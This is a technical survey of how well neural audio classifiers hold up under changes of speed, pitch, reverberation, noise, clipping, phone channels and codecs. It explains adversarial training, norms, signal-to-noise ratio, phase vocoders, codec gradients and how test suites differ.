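# Robustness of neural audio classifiers to changes of speed, pitch, room, noise and compression

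## How audio classifiers work and what adversarial training protects

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a label to a sound recording, such as the spoken word "stop", a species of bird, a siren, or a genuine or synthetic voice. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled recordings, and they make few mistakes on new recordings of the same kind. *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.6% accuracy on ESC-50, a standard test of 2,000 environmental sounds in 50 classes, and 98.3% on short spoken commands.

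Such figures describe recordings that reach the network much as the test's makers prepared them. In ordinary use, someone may play the sound slightly faster, record it in an echoing room, or send it over a phone network that compresses it. These changes can alter the classifier's label even when a human listener would give the same answer. An attacker can also force a wrong label by adding a faint signal computed for that purpose. The standard defence against such signals is adversarial training, which protects a small neighbourhood of inputs around each training recording. Whether it also helps against changes in speed and pitch, echo and phone lines is far less settled.

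### From waveform to label

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. The resulting list of numbers, called samples, is the waveform. At 16 kHz, a common sampling rate for speech, one second of sound is 16,000 samples. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) presents a widely used collection of 105,829 clips at this rate, recorded from 2,618 speakers. Each clip contains one of 35 words and lasts a second or less. Each sample is a 16-bit integer, which software usually rescales to lie between −1 and 1.

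The input to many classifiers is a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of sound energy over time and frequency, instead of the waveform itself. With the keyword settings from *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), software cuts the 16,000 samples of a one-second clip of the word "stop" into overlapping windows of 400 samples (25 milliseconds). A new window starts every 160 samples, which makes about 100 windows. A Fourier transform computes the energy in each window at each frequency up to 8 kHz. The software pools these frequencies into 64 bands on the mel scale, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, because listeners judge loudness by ratios. The result is a grid of 64 by about 100 cells, or some 6,400 numbers. The grid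 does not hold enough information to recover the exact waveform.

One common design for the remaining step is a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. *AST* (2021) describes an audio version that uses 128 mel bands instead of 64 and divides the grid into overlapping patches of 16 by 16 cells, 108 for a one-second clip. The network combines information across the patches into one summary vector, and a last layer converts that vector into a score for each class. In a keyword task, the label is the class with the highest score.

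Researchers count the mistakes differently from task to task. Four scores recur:

| Score | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of recordings that receive the correct label | Higher |
| Equal error rate | Error rate of a yes-or-no detector at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent | Lower |
| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript | Lower |
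| Class mean average precision | Quality of the model's ranking of recordings for each class, averaged over classes with equal weight | Higher |

Class mean average precision suits recordings in which several classes occur at once. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics*, use it for birdsong, where a rare species should count as much as a common one. They caution that it becomes unstable for classes with very few examples.

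### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is any change to a recording before it reaches the classifier. The kind that theory handles most easily is an added signal δ whose size stays below a limit, epsilon (ε). Two measures of size, or norms, dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the samples, while the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one sample. The recordings within distance ε of the original x form a ball, whose contents depend on the norm. A click that shifts a single sample by 1 has a norm of 1 in both cases. A faint hiss that shifts all 16,000 samples by 0.01 has an l-infinity norm of 0.01 and an l2 norm of about 1.26. An l-infinity limit of 0.01 therefore admits the hiss and excludes the click, and an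 l2 limit of 1.1 does the reverse.

Audio engineers prefer to state the size of a disturbance relative to the recording, as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

A higher SNR means a smaller disturbance, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in the norm, or a hundred in power. A minimum SNR of s decibels restricts the disturbance to an l2 ball of radius $\|x\|_2\,10^{-s/20}$, so the permitted disturbance grows with the loudness of the recording. If the keyword clip has a root-mean-square level of 0.1, the hiss described above has an SNR of exactly 20 dB. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes adversarial training of a speech recogniser with a minimum SNR of 22 dB during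 training and 27 dB in the tests. The perturbations can therefore reach about 8% of the recording's norm in training and 4.5% in the tests.

A value of epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the clips and whether the limit applies to the waveform or the spectrogram. Park and colleagues obtained the same l2 radius, 0.008, on keyword clips and on environmental sounds, but it corresponded to 84 dB on the keywords and 91 dB on the environmental sounds. Clip length alone explains the 7 dB gap, because both sets had the same average level, but the environmental sounds last five seconds instead of one, which makes their norm √5 times as large. A ball around a log-mel spectrogram does not correspond to any ball around the waveform, because the conversion from waveform to spectrogram is nonlinear and not reversible. The epsilon of 0.1 that Heinrich and colleagues set on standardised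 spectrograms therefore cannot be compared directly with 0.1 on a waveform.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the correct label y of a recording x gets a low score. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an opponent inside this procedure:

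$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all δ with an l-infinity norm of at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss on each training recording. The outer minimisation is the defence, which changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed recordings. New perturbations are then computed against the changed weights, and the cycle repeats. S does not have to be a ball, although Mądry and colleagues used l-infinity balls around images and left richer notions of similarity for later work.

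Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD for an l-infinity ball is

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

Suppose that epsilon is 0.01 on the waveform of the keyword clip and that the search takes ten steps of size α = 0.002. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the loss for each of the 16,000 samples, uses only its sign, and shifts the sample by 0.002 in the direction that raises the loss. A sample with the value 0.300 and a positive gradient moves to 0.302. If its gradient stays positive, it reaches 0.310 after five steps. A sixth step would take it to 0.312, outside the ball, so the program clips it back to 0.310. At the end, no sample is more than 0.01 from its original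 value, but the thousands of small shifts together raise the loss. For an l2 ball, the program divides the gradient by its norm instead of taking signs, and scales the perturbation down whenever the perturbation's norm exceeds the limit.

Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training against ten-step PGD takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Many researchers therefore train with a single large step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is a much weaker search. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) reports both attacks on a keyword transformer that labelled 98.37% of clean clips correctly. With epsilon at 0.01, FGSM lowered its accuracy to 91.12% and ten-step PGD lowered it to 54.35%.

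Even the lower figure is only an upper limit on the network's true worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find harmful perturbations for more of the clips. The PGD in that comparison was fairly coarse, with steps as large as epsilon. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that a careful PGD search is reliable. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not find much worse perturbations. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs, and it does not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that do far more harm.

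### Average error, worst-case error and distribution shift

The word "robustness" covers several quantities that need not move together. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separated average-case from worst-case performance. A corruption, in this usage, is a realistic perturbation such as street noise or compression that nobody has tailored to the model. If c is a corruption drawn at random from a collection C, the average-case robustness of a classifier f is

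$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right],$$

the probability of a correct label after a typical disturbance. Worst-case robustness is the share of recordings that keep their correct label under every perturbation in the permitted set S. A single harmful δ among countless harmless ones is enough for a failure in the worst case, and it hardly affects the average.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the recordings a classifier is trained on and those it is later used on. The new recordings may involve other microphones, other weather, or birds of the same species with a regional dialect. Robustness is measured by the error on these recordings. The test clips have no clean versions to measure a distance from, so there is no epsilon to limit that distance. In the birdsong data of Heinrich and colleagues, the training recordings focus on individual birds,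 whereas the test recordings capture whole soundscapes with background noise and overlapping calls.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues directly compared the average and worst case at equal energy. They added disturbances to 918 spoken sentences and measured the word error rate of a speech recogniser built on WavLM, a pretrained speech network. The rate was 0.04 on clean speech. At an SNR of 20 dB, the babble of many voices raised it by 0.01, while a PGD perturbation of the same l2 norm raised it by 0.47. At 0 dB, where the disturbance is as strong as the speech, the gap was narrower, with increases of 0.72 for babble and 0.94 for PGD. A single competing talker at 0 dB raised the rate by 1.00. That voice had the same norm as the PGD perturbation, so PGD had not found the most harmful disturbance within the limit, partly because this version maximised the distortion inside the network and not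 the number of wrong words.

Augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the data, helps in the average case but gives little protection in the worst case. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which random perturbations improved average robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) reports that training with random sound filters likewise did not stop an attacker who picked the most harmful filter, and that training against such filters helped but somewhat reduced accuracy on unfiltered speech.

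There is less evidence on the opposite transfer, from worst-case training to the average case. *PRBench* (2025) calls the gains reported up to then anecdotal and sets up a common benchmark to measure them. In an early study of images, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against l-infinity perturbations made classifiers substantially more robust to common disturbances such as noise and blur, even though attackers had already found a way around it. Findings on distribution shift conflict. In earlier work, adversarial training made models less robust to shift, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies conditions under which it makes them more robust.

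### An early test on environmental sounds

Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, adversarially trained six networks designed for images on spectrograms of street and household sounds, using one-step FGSM perturbations. They then ran six kinds of attack against each network. The average fooling rate was between 49% and 59% when the l2 norm of the perturbation was limited to 3, and above 90% for every network when it was unlimited.

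The 90% success rate is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the researchers increased the attacks' budgets until they passed that mark. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, an attacker could replace a dog's bark with a siren. To reach that rate against the adversarially trained networks, attackers needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as for the ordinary ones. Adversarial training had therefore enlarged the protected region somewhat, though larger perturbations still fooled the networks. It also reduced recognition accuracy by between 7% and 29%, depending on the network and the type of spectrogram.

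Many everyday changes also fall outside this small ball. Playing a keyword slightly faster shifts nearly every peak of the waveform, which changes many samples by far more than 0.01, so the min-max objective gives no guarantee for such a recording. Heinrich and colleagues nevertheless give a reason to expect some benefit, in their case for birdsong. A network that must keep the same label under many tailored perturbations may come to rely on sturdier features of the sound, and those features may also survive wind, distance or a different microphone. Experiments are therefore needed to answer the central question of whether protection within the ball extends to everyday changes, and to which ones.

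## Writing speed, pitch, room, noise and compression as perturbations

Experiments on everyday changes must define each change exactly. Most of these changes use a fixed rule to turn the recording x into a new recording y, with only one or two parameters, such as playback speed or noise level. These parameters replace epsilon as the measure of severity. An added signal δ in a norm ball, by contrast, has as many free parameters as the recording has samples.

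Many of the ranges below come from two test suites. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tests speech recognisers and defines four levels of severity for most changes. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2025) applies 18 changes to genuine and synthetic voices.

### Noise at a chosen level

To add a noise recording n at an SNR of s decibels, software first scales the noise:

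$$y = x + g\,n, \qquad g = \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|n\|_2}\,10^{-s/20}.$$

For a keyword clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.1, an SNR of 10 dB requires noise at a level of 0.032. Shah and colleagues cut the noise to the length of the speech, or repeat it if it is too short. The noise may be street sounds, music, other talkers or synthetic hiss. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, while pink and brown noise have progressively more power at low frequencies. *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026) describes tests with all three, at SNRs from 20 down to 5 dB.

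In each cell of a spectrogram, the energies of speech and noise add on average. Noise raises a cell by only 0.04 dB if the speech there is 20 dB above the noise, but by 20 dB if the speech is 20 dB below it. On the logarithmic scale, noise therefore mostly fills in the quiet cells, such as pauses and weak high frequencies.

The SNR is an average over the whole clip, including its pauses. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, found that each party in real call-centre recordings spoke for a median of only 38% of the time. If the rest of such a recording were silent, the SNR during speech would be 4.2 dB higher than the nominal SNR. Two clips with the same nominal SNR can therefore differ noticeably in difficulty.

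Some studies set a mixing weight instead. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Data Augmentation for Environmental Sound Classification* (Salamon and Bello, 2016) mixes a recording x with noise n as y = (1 − w)x + wn, with w drawn between 0.1 and 0.5. If x and n are equally loud, this gives SNRs from 19 dB down to 0 dB. If x is much quieter than n, the same weights give far lower SNRs, so weights from different datasets are not comparable.

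There is no standard for what counts as severe noise. *MRMAD* (2026), which tests whether audio-language models detect degraded sound, uses signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 15 dB for its "audible" level and −10 to −5 dB for its "strong" level, where the noise is about 3 to 10 times as powerful as the original sound.

### Rooms, microphones and filters

A clap in a room reaches the microphone first directly, then as separate reflections from the walls, and finally as a dense, fading tail. The room impulse response h is the recording of this sequence for an ideal click. Speech is a long series of samples, each of which sets off its own scaled copy of h, and the microphone picks up their sum:

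$$y_t = \sum_k h_k\,x_{t-k}.$$

This operation is convolution, written y = h ∗ x. The usual measure of severity is RT60, the time the reverberation takes to fall by 60 dB. Shah and colleagues use simulated rooms with average RT60 values from 0.27 to 1.33 seconds. Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, covers 0.1 to 2 seconds. A simulated response need not come from a real room. The image method, which *Real-time Speech Restoration using Data Prediction Mean Flows* (2026) uses, treats the walls as mirrors and adds up the sound from the mirrored sources.

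In a spectrogram, reverberation leaves a trail to the right of every sound. With an RT60 of 0.58 seconds, the trail fades by about 1 dB per 10-millisecond column, slowly enough to fill the short gaps between syllables. In the simplest case, a single echo, h has two spikes, one for the direct sound and one for the delayed copy.

Microphones, loudspeakers and transmission lines also act as filters. Their impulse responses are usually much shorter than a room's, so engineers describe them by their effect on each frequency f:

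$$Y(f) = H(f)\,X(f).$$

X and Y are the spectra of the original and the filtered recording, and H is the filter's frequency response. In a log-mel spectrogram, a fixed filter adds nearly the same number of decibels to a given band in every column. A low-pass filter removes the high bands and a high-pass filter removes the low ones. *MRMAD* lowers the low-pass cut-off for speech from 4,250–5,500 Hz at the mildest level to 750–1,500 Hz at the strongest. It uses separate ranges for music and other sounds, which depend differently on high frequencies. An attacker can also tailor H to a particular classifier.

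A realistic recording chain often combines filters with other changes. To imitate speech that one phone plays and another records, *Mega-ASR* (2026) resamples the speech, adds device-like noise, and then applies a high-pass and a low-pass filter.

### Gain and clipping

Gain multiplies every sample by the same factor, y = gx. In a log-mel spectrogram, it adds 20 log₁₀ g decibels to every cell, so a tenfold gain adds 20 dB everywhere. Clipping cuts off every sample beyond a limit c:

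$$y_t = \max(-c,\ \min(c,\ x_t)).$$

The flattened peaks add energy at multiples of the original frequencies, which shows up as extra lines or haze in the upper bands.

Gain easily causes clipping. If the waveform must stay between −1 and 1, a tenfold gain pushes every sample above 0.1 in magnitude past the limit. Shah and colleagues amplify speech 10 to 40 times with a library function that clips the result at −1 and 1, so for most recordings their "gain" condition tests severe clipping.

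Dynamic-range compression narrows the gap between loud and quiet passages, and is similar to clipping but gentler. At a ratio of 6:1, each 6 dB of input above a threshold becomes 1 dB of output. Dynamic-range compression is unrelated to file compression, although both are commonly called "compression".

### Speed, tempo and pitch

A speed change has the effect of a record that turns too fast or too slowly. With a factor α,

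$$y(t) = x(\alpha t).$$

Software changes a clip's speed by resampling, which computes values of the waveform between the stored samples. At α = 1.25, output sample 10 takes the value of the original at position 12.5. The clip becomes shorter by the factor α, and every frequency rises by the same factor because sin(2πft) becomes sin(2πfαt). The pitch therefore moves by 12 log₂ α semitones, which is 3.9 at α = 1.25 and an octave at α = 2.

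Speed changes also affect the top of the spectrogram because the sampling rate is fixed. A recording sampled at 16 kHz cannot hold frequencies above 8 kHz, so speeding it up by 1.25 loses everything originally above 6.4 kHz, while halving its speed leaves the region above 4 kHz empty. On a logarithmic frequency axis, the rest of the pattern shifts by log α without changing shape. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector around this property and tests it at speeds between 0.7 and 1.4. The mel scale is only partly logarithmic, so the shift is not exact on a log-mel spectrogram.

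Time-stretching changes the duration but keeps the pitch. The naive method is to cut the recording into short overlapping frames and lay them down closer together or further apart. In a steady tone, however, the waves in neighbouring frames then no longer line up, and they partly cancel. The phase vocoder prevents this by adjusting each wave's phase, its position within its cycle. Lubis, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Rate Harmonic-Percussive Time-Scale Modification with Real-Time Playback in Python*, describe the procedure for frames of N = 2,048 samples at a sampling rate F of 22,050 Hz, or 93 milliseconds per frame. If β is the new duration divided by the old one, the steps are as follows:

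1. Take frames from the original at a spacing of A = S/β samples, where S = 512 is their spacing in the output. Doubling the duration requires A = 256.
2. Fade each frame in and out with a bell-shaped window and compute its Fourier transform. The result is a magnitude and a phase φ for each frequency bin k.
3. Estimate the exact frequency in each bin from the change of phase since the previous frame, and compute a new phase that fits the output spacing.
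4. Combine the original magnitudes with the new phases, transform the frame back into a waveform and apply the window again.
5. Add the frames together in the output, 512 samples apart.

The third step relies on two formulas:

$$\hat f_t[k] = f_k + \frac{\Psi\left(\phi_t[k]-\phi_{t-1}[k]-2\pi f_k A/F\right)}{2\pi A/F}, \qquad \phi'_t[k] = \phi'_{t-1}[k] + 2\pi \hat f_t[k]\,\frac{S}{F}.$$

Here f_k = kF/N is the centre frequency of the bin, Ψ brings an angle into the range from −π to π, and φ′ is the new phase. For example, a steady 440 Hz tone might be stretched to twice its duration. The nearest bin is centred on 441.43 Hz, and a wave of that frequency would complete 5.125 cycles in 256 samples. The measured phase is 0.017 of a cycle behind, which corresponds to 1.43 Hz, so the estimate is 440 Hz. The output frames are 512 samples apart, so the new phase must advance by 10.217 cycles from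 one frame to the next for the waves to line up again.

This correction treats each frequency separately. A click consists of many frequencies that peak at the same instant, and the phase vocoder loses that alignment. As *Listening to the magnetosphere* (2022) explains, short sounds smear over roughly the length of a frame, here 93 milliseconds. *A time-scale modification dataset with subjective quality labels* (2020) traces the "phasiness" of stretched sound to the same loss. Lubis and colleagues therefore use the phase vocoder only for the sustained part of a recording. For drums and other percussive sounds, they overlap much shorter frames of 256 samples without any phase correction.

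Another common method, WSOLA, shifts the frames slightly until neighbouring waveforms match. Shah and colleagues use it through the "tempo" effect in the audio program SoX. Two studies with the same stretch factor can therefore give a classifier audio with rather different artefacts.

Pitch-shifting changes the pitch of a recording but keeps its duration. To shift by n semitones, software stretches the recording to r = 2^(n/12) times its length and then speeds it up by r. For a rise of two semitones, r is 1.122, so a one-second clip grows to 1.122 seconds and then returns to one second with all its frequencies 12.2% higher. In speech, an upward shift also raises the resonances of the vocal tract, which makes the speaker sound smaller. Moving the rows of a log-frequency spectrogram also shifts the pitch and takes less computation. *Chord Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) compares the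 two methods as augmentation and finds nearly the same benefit, although moving the rows leaves empty ones at the edge.

The two suites cover the following ranges, from mild to severe:

| Change | Effect on the spectrogram | Shah and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Fills quiet cells | 30 to 0 dB SNR | 40 to 5 dB SNR |
| Echo | Adds a delayed copy | 125 to 1,000 ms | 100 to 900 ms |
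| Low-pass filter | Removes high bands | 4,000 to 500 Hz | Cut-off ratio 0.5 to 0.1 |
| High-pass filter | Removes low bands | 500 to 3,000 Hz | Cut-off ratio 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Speed change | Rescales time and frequency | 0.875 to 0.5 and 1.25 to 2 | Not listed separately |
| Time-stretching | Rescales time | 0.875 to 0.5 and 1.25 to 2 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Pitch-shifting | Rescales frequency | 3 to 12 semitones up or down | Up to 2 semitones up or down |

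The two suites differ most in pitch, where the smallest shift in one is larger than the largest in the other. Training ranges tend to be narrow. For example, *End-to-end Audio Deepfake Detection from RAW Waveforms* (2025) shifts pitch by at most two semitones and keeps tempo between 0.9 and 1.1 times the original.

### One name for different operations

Researchers use "speed", "time stretch" and "pitch shift" loosely. Li and colleagues list a "time stretch" but describe it as a change of playback speed. If so, their factors of 0.7 to 1.5 would also shift the pitch by −6.2 to +7 semitones, far beyond the two semitones of their pitch-shift test. *Sound Classification of Four Insect Classes* (2024) uses "speed changing" and "time stretching" for the same augmentation, with factors down to 0.25. At that factor, a true speed change would lower an insect's call by two octaves, while time-stretching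 would leave its pitch unchanged. *PitchBench* (2026) groups both operations under time-stretching, but states that the resampled notes move by an octave.

Papers also differ in whether a larger factor means faster or slower audio. A factor of 2 doubles the duration in Lubis and colleagues' notation but halves it in Shah and colleagues' tempo test. Dugelay and colleagues define a speed change as x(αt), which multiplies frequencies by α, but they give the frequency factor as 1/α.

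A one-second tone of 440 Hz is enough to identify the operation in a study's code:

| Operation | Duration afterwards | Frequency afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed change by 1.25 | 0.8 s | 550 Hz |
| Time-stretching to 0.8 of the length | 0.8 s | 440 Hz |
| Pitch-shifting by 3.9 semitones | 1 s | 550 Hz |

### The phone channel

A phone call narrows the frequency band, encodes the speech, may lose some of it in transmission and often filters out background noise. Zolkepli simulates the narrowing and encoding in five steps. The software applies a band-pass filter that keeps frequencies from 300 to 3,400 Hz, resamples the result to 8 kHz, and encodes and decodes it with a real codec. It then measures and removes the codec's delay, and resamples the speech to the 16 kHz that most speech models expect.

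The codecs in that study range from 64 kilobits per second for G.711, the standard of landline telephony, to 12 for Opus, a codec common in internet calls. Uncompressed 16-bit speech at 8 kHz needs 128. G.711 halves this by storing each sample in 8 bits on a roughly logarithmic scale. Its North American variant computes

$$F(x) = \mathrm{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+255\,|x|)}{\ln 256}$$

and rounds the result to one of 256 levels. The steps are fine for quiet samples and coarse for loud ones, so the rounding error grows with the speech. Lower bit rates require a model of the signal. The GSM codec, at 13 kilobits per second, transmits a description of the vocal tract's resonances and of the sound that excites them, and the receiver synthesises the speech again. Opus can combine such a model with a transform codec, which stores rounded frequency components. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency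 Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) argues that codecs of the model-based kind can smooth away the subtle traces of synthetic speech.

Some tests simulate the telephone without a codec. *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* uses only a band-pass filter, with limits of 300–3,400 or 500–3,000 Hz. Zolkepli's measurements partly justify this shortcut. A model trained on clean speech to locate word boundaries had an average error of 10.4 milliseconds. The band limit alone added 6.1 milliseconds, and the codecs added at most 1.3 more. Word boundaries are coarse features, however, and codecs could do much more harm to a task that depends on fine spectral detail. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) passes genuine and synthetic voices through real codecs, including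 G.711, G.722, AMR, Speex, Opus and MP3, and randomises the bit rate where the codec allows it.

Even a careful simulation differs from real lines. Zolkepli compared the simulated channel with 116 single-speaker tracks from 58 calls. The upper edge of the band was similar, at 3,312 Hz in the simulation and 3,281 Hz in the real calls. The lower edge was at 250 Hz in the simulation but 94 Hz in the real calls, so the textbook limit of 300 Hz had removed low frequencies that real calls retained. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) randomly varies the lower limit between 200 and 400 Hz and the upper limit between 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. Its severe version narrows the band further and adds dynamic-range compression, distortion, heavy noise, a 50 Hz mains hum and dropouts of 50 to 200 milliseconds.

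Internet calls travel in packets, each holding a few hundredths of a second of speech, and some packets never arrive. The simplest simulation sets random segments of the waveform to zero. *DialogueSidon* (2026) does this to 9% of the segments, each 20 to 200 milliseconds long. Real losses tend to come in bursts. *TELEVAL* (2025) imitates them with the Gilbert model, in which the network switches between a good state and a bad one. In its simplest form, every packet arrives in the good state and none in the bad one. If p is the chance of entering the bad state at each packet and q the chance of leaving it,

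$$\text{loss rate} = \frac{p}{p+q}, \qquad \text{average burst} = \frac{1}{q}\ \text{packets}.$$

For a 10% loss rate in bursts that average three packets, q is 1/3 and p is 0.037. With 20-millisecond packets, the average gap is 60 milliseconds, long enough to remove a consonant. *TELEVAL* includes loss rates from 10% to 50%. Real decoders usually fill a gap by extrapolating speech from the packets before it, so setting the gap to zero only roughly approximates what a listener would receive.

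Phones also suppress background noise before encoding. A basic suppressor estimates the noise energy N̂² in each cell of a spectrogram and multiplies the cell by

$$G = \max\left(G_{\min},\ 1-\frac{\hat N^2}{|X|^2}\right).$$

The suppressor leaves cells far above the estimated noise almost unchanged and shrinks cells near it towards the floor G_min. If the estimate is too high, the suppressor also removes weak speech, such as a soft "f". *Real-time Speech Restoration using Data Prediction Mean Flows* includes this excessive suppression among its simulated faults.

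### Why a codec blocks ordinary gradients

The same noise recording can be added to any speech, but a codec's error, C(x) − x, depends on the recording x. The encoder allocates its limited bits according to the sound at each moment, and MP3 in particular stores sounds less precisely when louder sounds nearby are likely to mask them. Coding two voices together therefore gives a different result from coding each one separately and adding the results, and one cannot compute a codec's error once and add it to every recording.

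Codecs cause trouble for adversarial training because PGD relies on how the loss changes when a sample changes slightly. Suppose that a codec rounds to multiples of 0.1, so that inputs of 0.32 and 0.33 both become 0.3. The slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives PGD no direction to move in, and it is undefined where the output jumps, such as at 0.35. Discrete choices within the codec, such as which coding mode to use for a frame, cause the same problem.

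The most common remedy is the straight-through estimator, which *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) writes in essence as

$$\tilde y = C(x) + x - \mathrm{sg}(x).$$

The operator sg returns its input unchanged but blocks gradients. In the forward pass, x and sg(x) cancel, so the classifier receives the actual codec output. In the backward pass, only x has a gradient, so the program computes gradients as if the codec had left the recording unchanged. *SpectroStream* (2025) uses the same method for the rounding step inside a neural codec, a network trained to compress sound.

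Another option is to train a network to imitate the codec and take gradients from the imitation. *Style Transfer of Audio Effects with Differentiable Signal Processing* (2022) describes a hybrid that uses the real processor in the forward pass and the imitation in the backward pass. According to *A Projection-Based Surrogate Gradient Interpretation for Neural Codec Wrappers* (2026), which is on video codecs, such an imitation fits only one codec at one quality setting. A program can also estimate the slope numerically by nudging all samples in a random direction, measuring the loss on both sides and dividing the difference by the size of the nudge. Each estimate takes only two runs of the codec, but it is very noisy with 16,000 samples.

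All these gradients are approximations, so an attack that fails through a codec is weak evidence that the classifier is robust. Codec delay can add further error to the gradients. Zolkepli found that MP3 encoding and decoding at 8 kHz delays every recording by 1,105 samples, or 138 milliseconds. If the delay remains, the straight-through estimator assigns each gradient to a sample 138 milliseconds away from the one that caused it.

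### The order of combined changes

In a phone call from an echoing room, the changes happen in a fixed physical order:

$$y = C\left(m * (h * x + g\,n)\right).$$

The room h alters the speech x, the noise gn mixes with it in the air, the microphone m picks up both, and the codec C compresses the mixture. *Sidon* (2025) follows the same logic, applying reverberation, noise, band limitation, clipping, codec compression and packet loss, each with a probability of 50%.

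Pure filters such as h and m can be applied to the speech in either order, but the order of other steps matters. If the noise is added before the room response is applied, as in h ∗ (x + gn), it reverberates as though it came from the talker's mouth. *Real-time Speech Restoration using Data Prediction Mean Flows* gives each talker a separate impulse response within the same room, because talkers sit in different places.

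The point in the processing chain where noise is added also changes its effective level. White noise in a 16 kHz recording spreads its power evenly up to 8 kHz, and a telephone filter from 300 to 3,400 Hz keeps 39% of that power. If the speech loses almost nothing, the filter raises the SNR by about 4 dB. Noise added after the filter keeps its full power and also fills the bands that the filter should have emptied, which gives a classifier a cue that no real call contains. An SNR of 10 dB in a combined test is therefore incomplete unless the study also states where in the chain it applies.

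### When a change stops preserving the label

A robustness test assumes that the change leaves the correct label the same. Salamon and Bello made this an explicit condition for augmentation, so a slightly altered siren must still be a siren. Whether the condition holds depends on the task as much as on the parameter. A shift of one semitone doesn't affect the label of a spoken command, but in chord recognition it turns C major into C sharp major, so the label must change too.

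Listeners may notice a change in a sound and still give it the same label. According to *The Human Auditory System and Audio* (2023), people can detect pitch differences as small as a hundredth of a semitone under good conditions, and those who cannot hear a difference of a full semitone are considered tone deaf. Jeong treats shifts of one or two semitones as natural variation and shifts of four or eight as changes to the apparent source of the sound. This boundary is plausible, but Jeong based it on general tendencies of perception, not on a listening test. By Jeong's standard, most of the pitch shifts in Shah and colleagues' suite go beyond natural variation, although the words of a sentence may still be recognizable.

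The evidence from listeners is better for fast speech. *Effects of Various Extents of High-Frequency Hearing Loss on Speech Recognition* reports that recognition fell in all groups, including listeners with normal hearing, as speech was shortened from its full duration to 0.6 of it, and was lower still in noise. *The recognition of time-compressed speech as a function of age* reports that older and middle-aged listeners coped worse with strong compression than younger ones, in tests with cochlear implants or with speech processed to imitate them. The fastest tempo in Shah and colleagues' suite shortens speech further, to half its duration, so people may also make some of the errors a recogniser makes at that level.

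Researchers sometimes replace listeners with an automatic quality score. Li and colleagues mostly restrict their tests to recordings that score at least 3 out of 5 on ViSQOL, a model of perceived similarity to the original. Such scores are questionable for changes of pitch and speed. Shah and colleagues report two measures of degradation, where higher scores are worse. On PESQ, which compares a recording with its original, a rise of three semitones scores 85.7, a full octave 86.3 and white noise as loud as the speech 86.1. Any mismatch in pitch apparently produces a PESQ score close to the worst possible. On DNSMOS, which is computed from the altered recording without the original, the three-semitone shift scores 32 and the noise 117.

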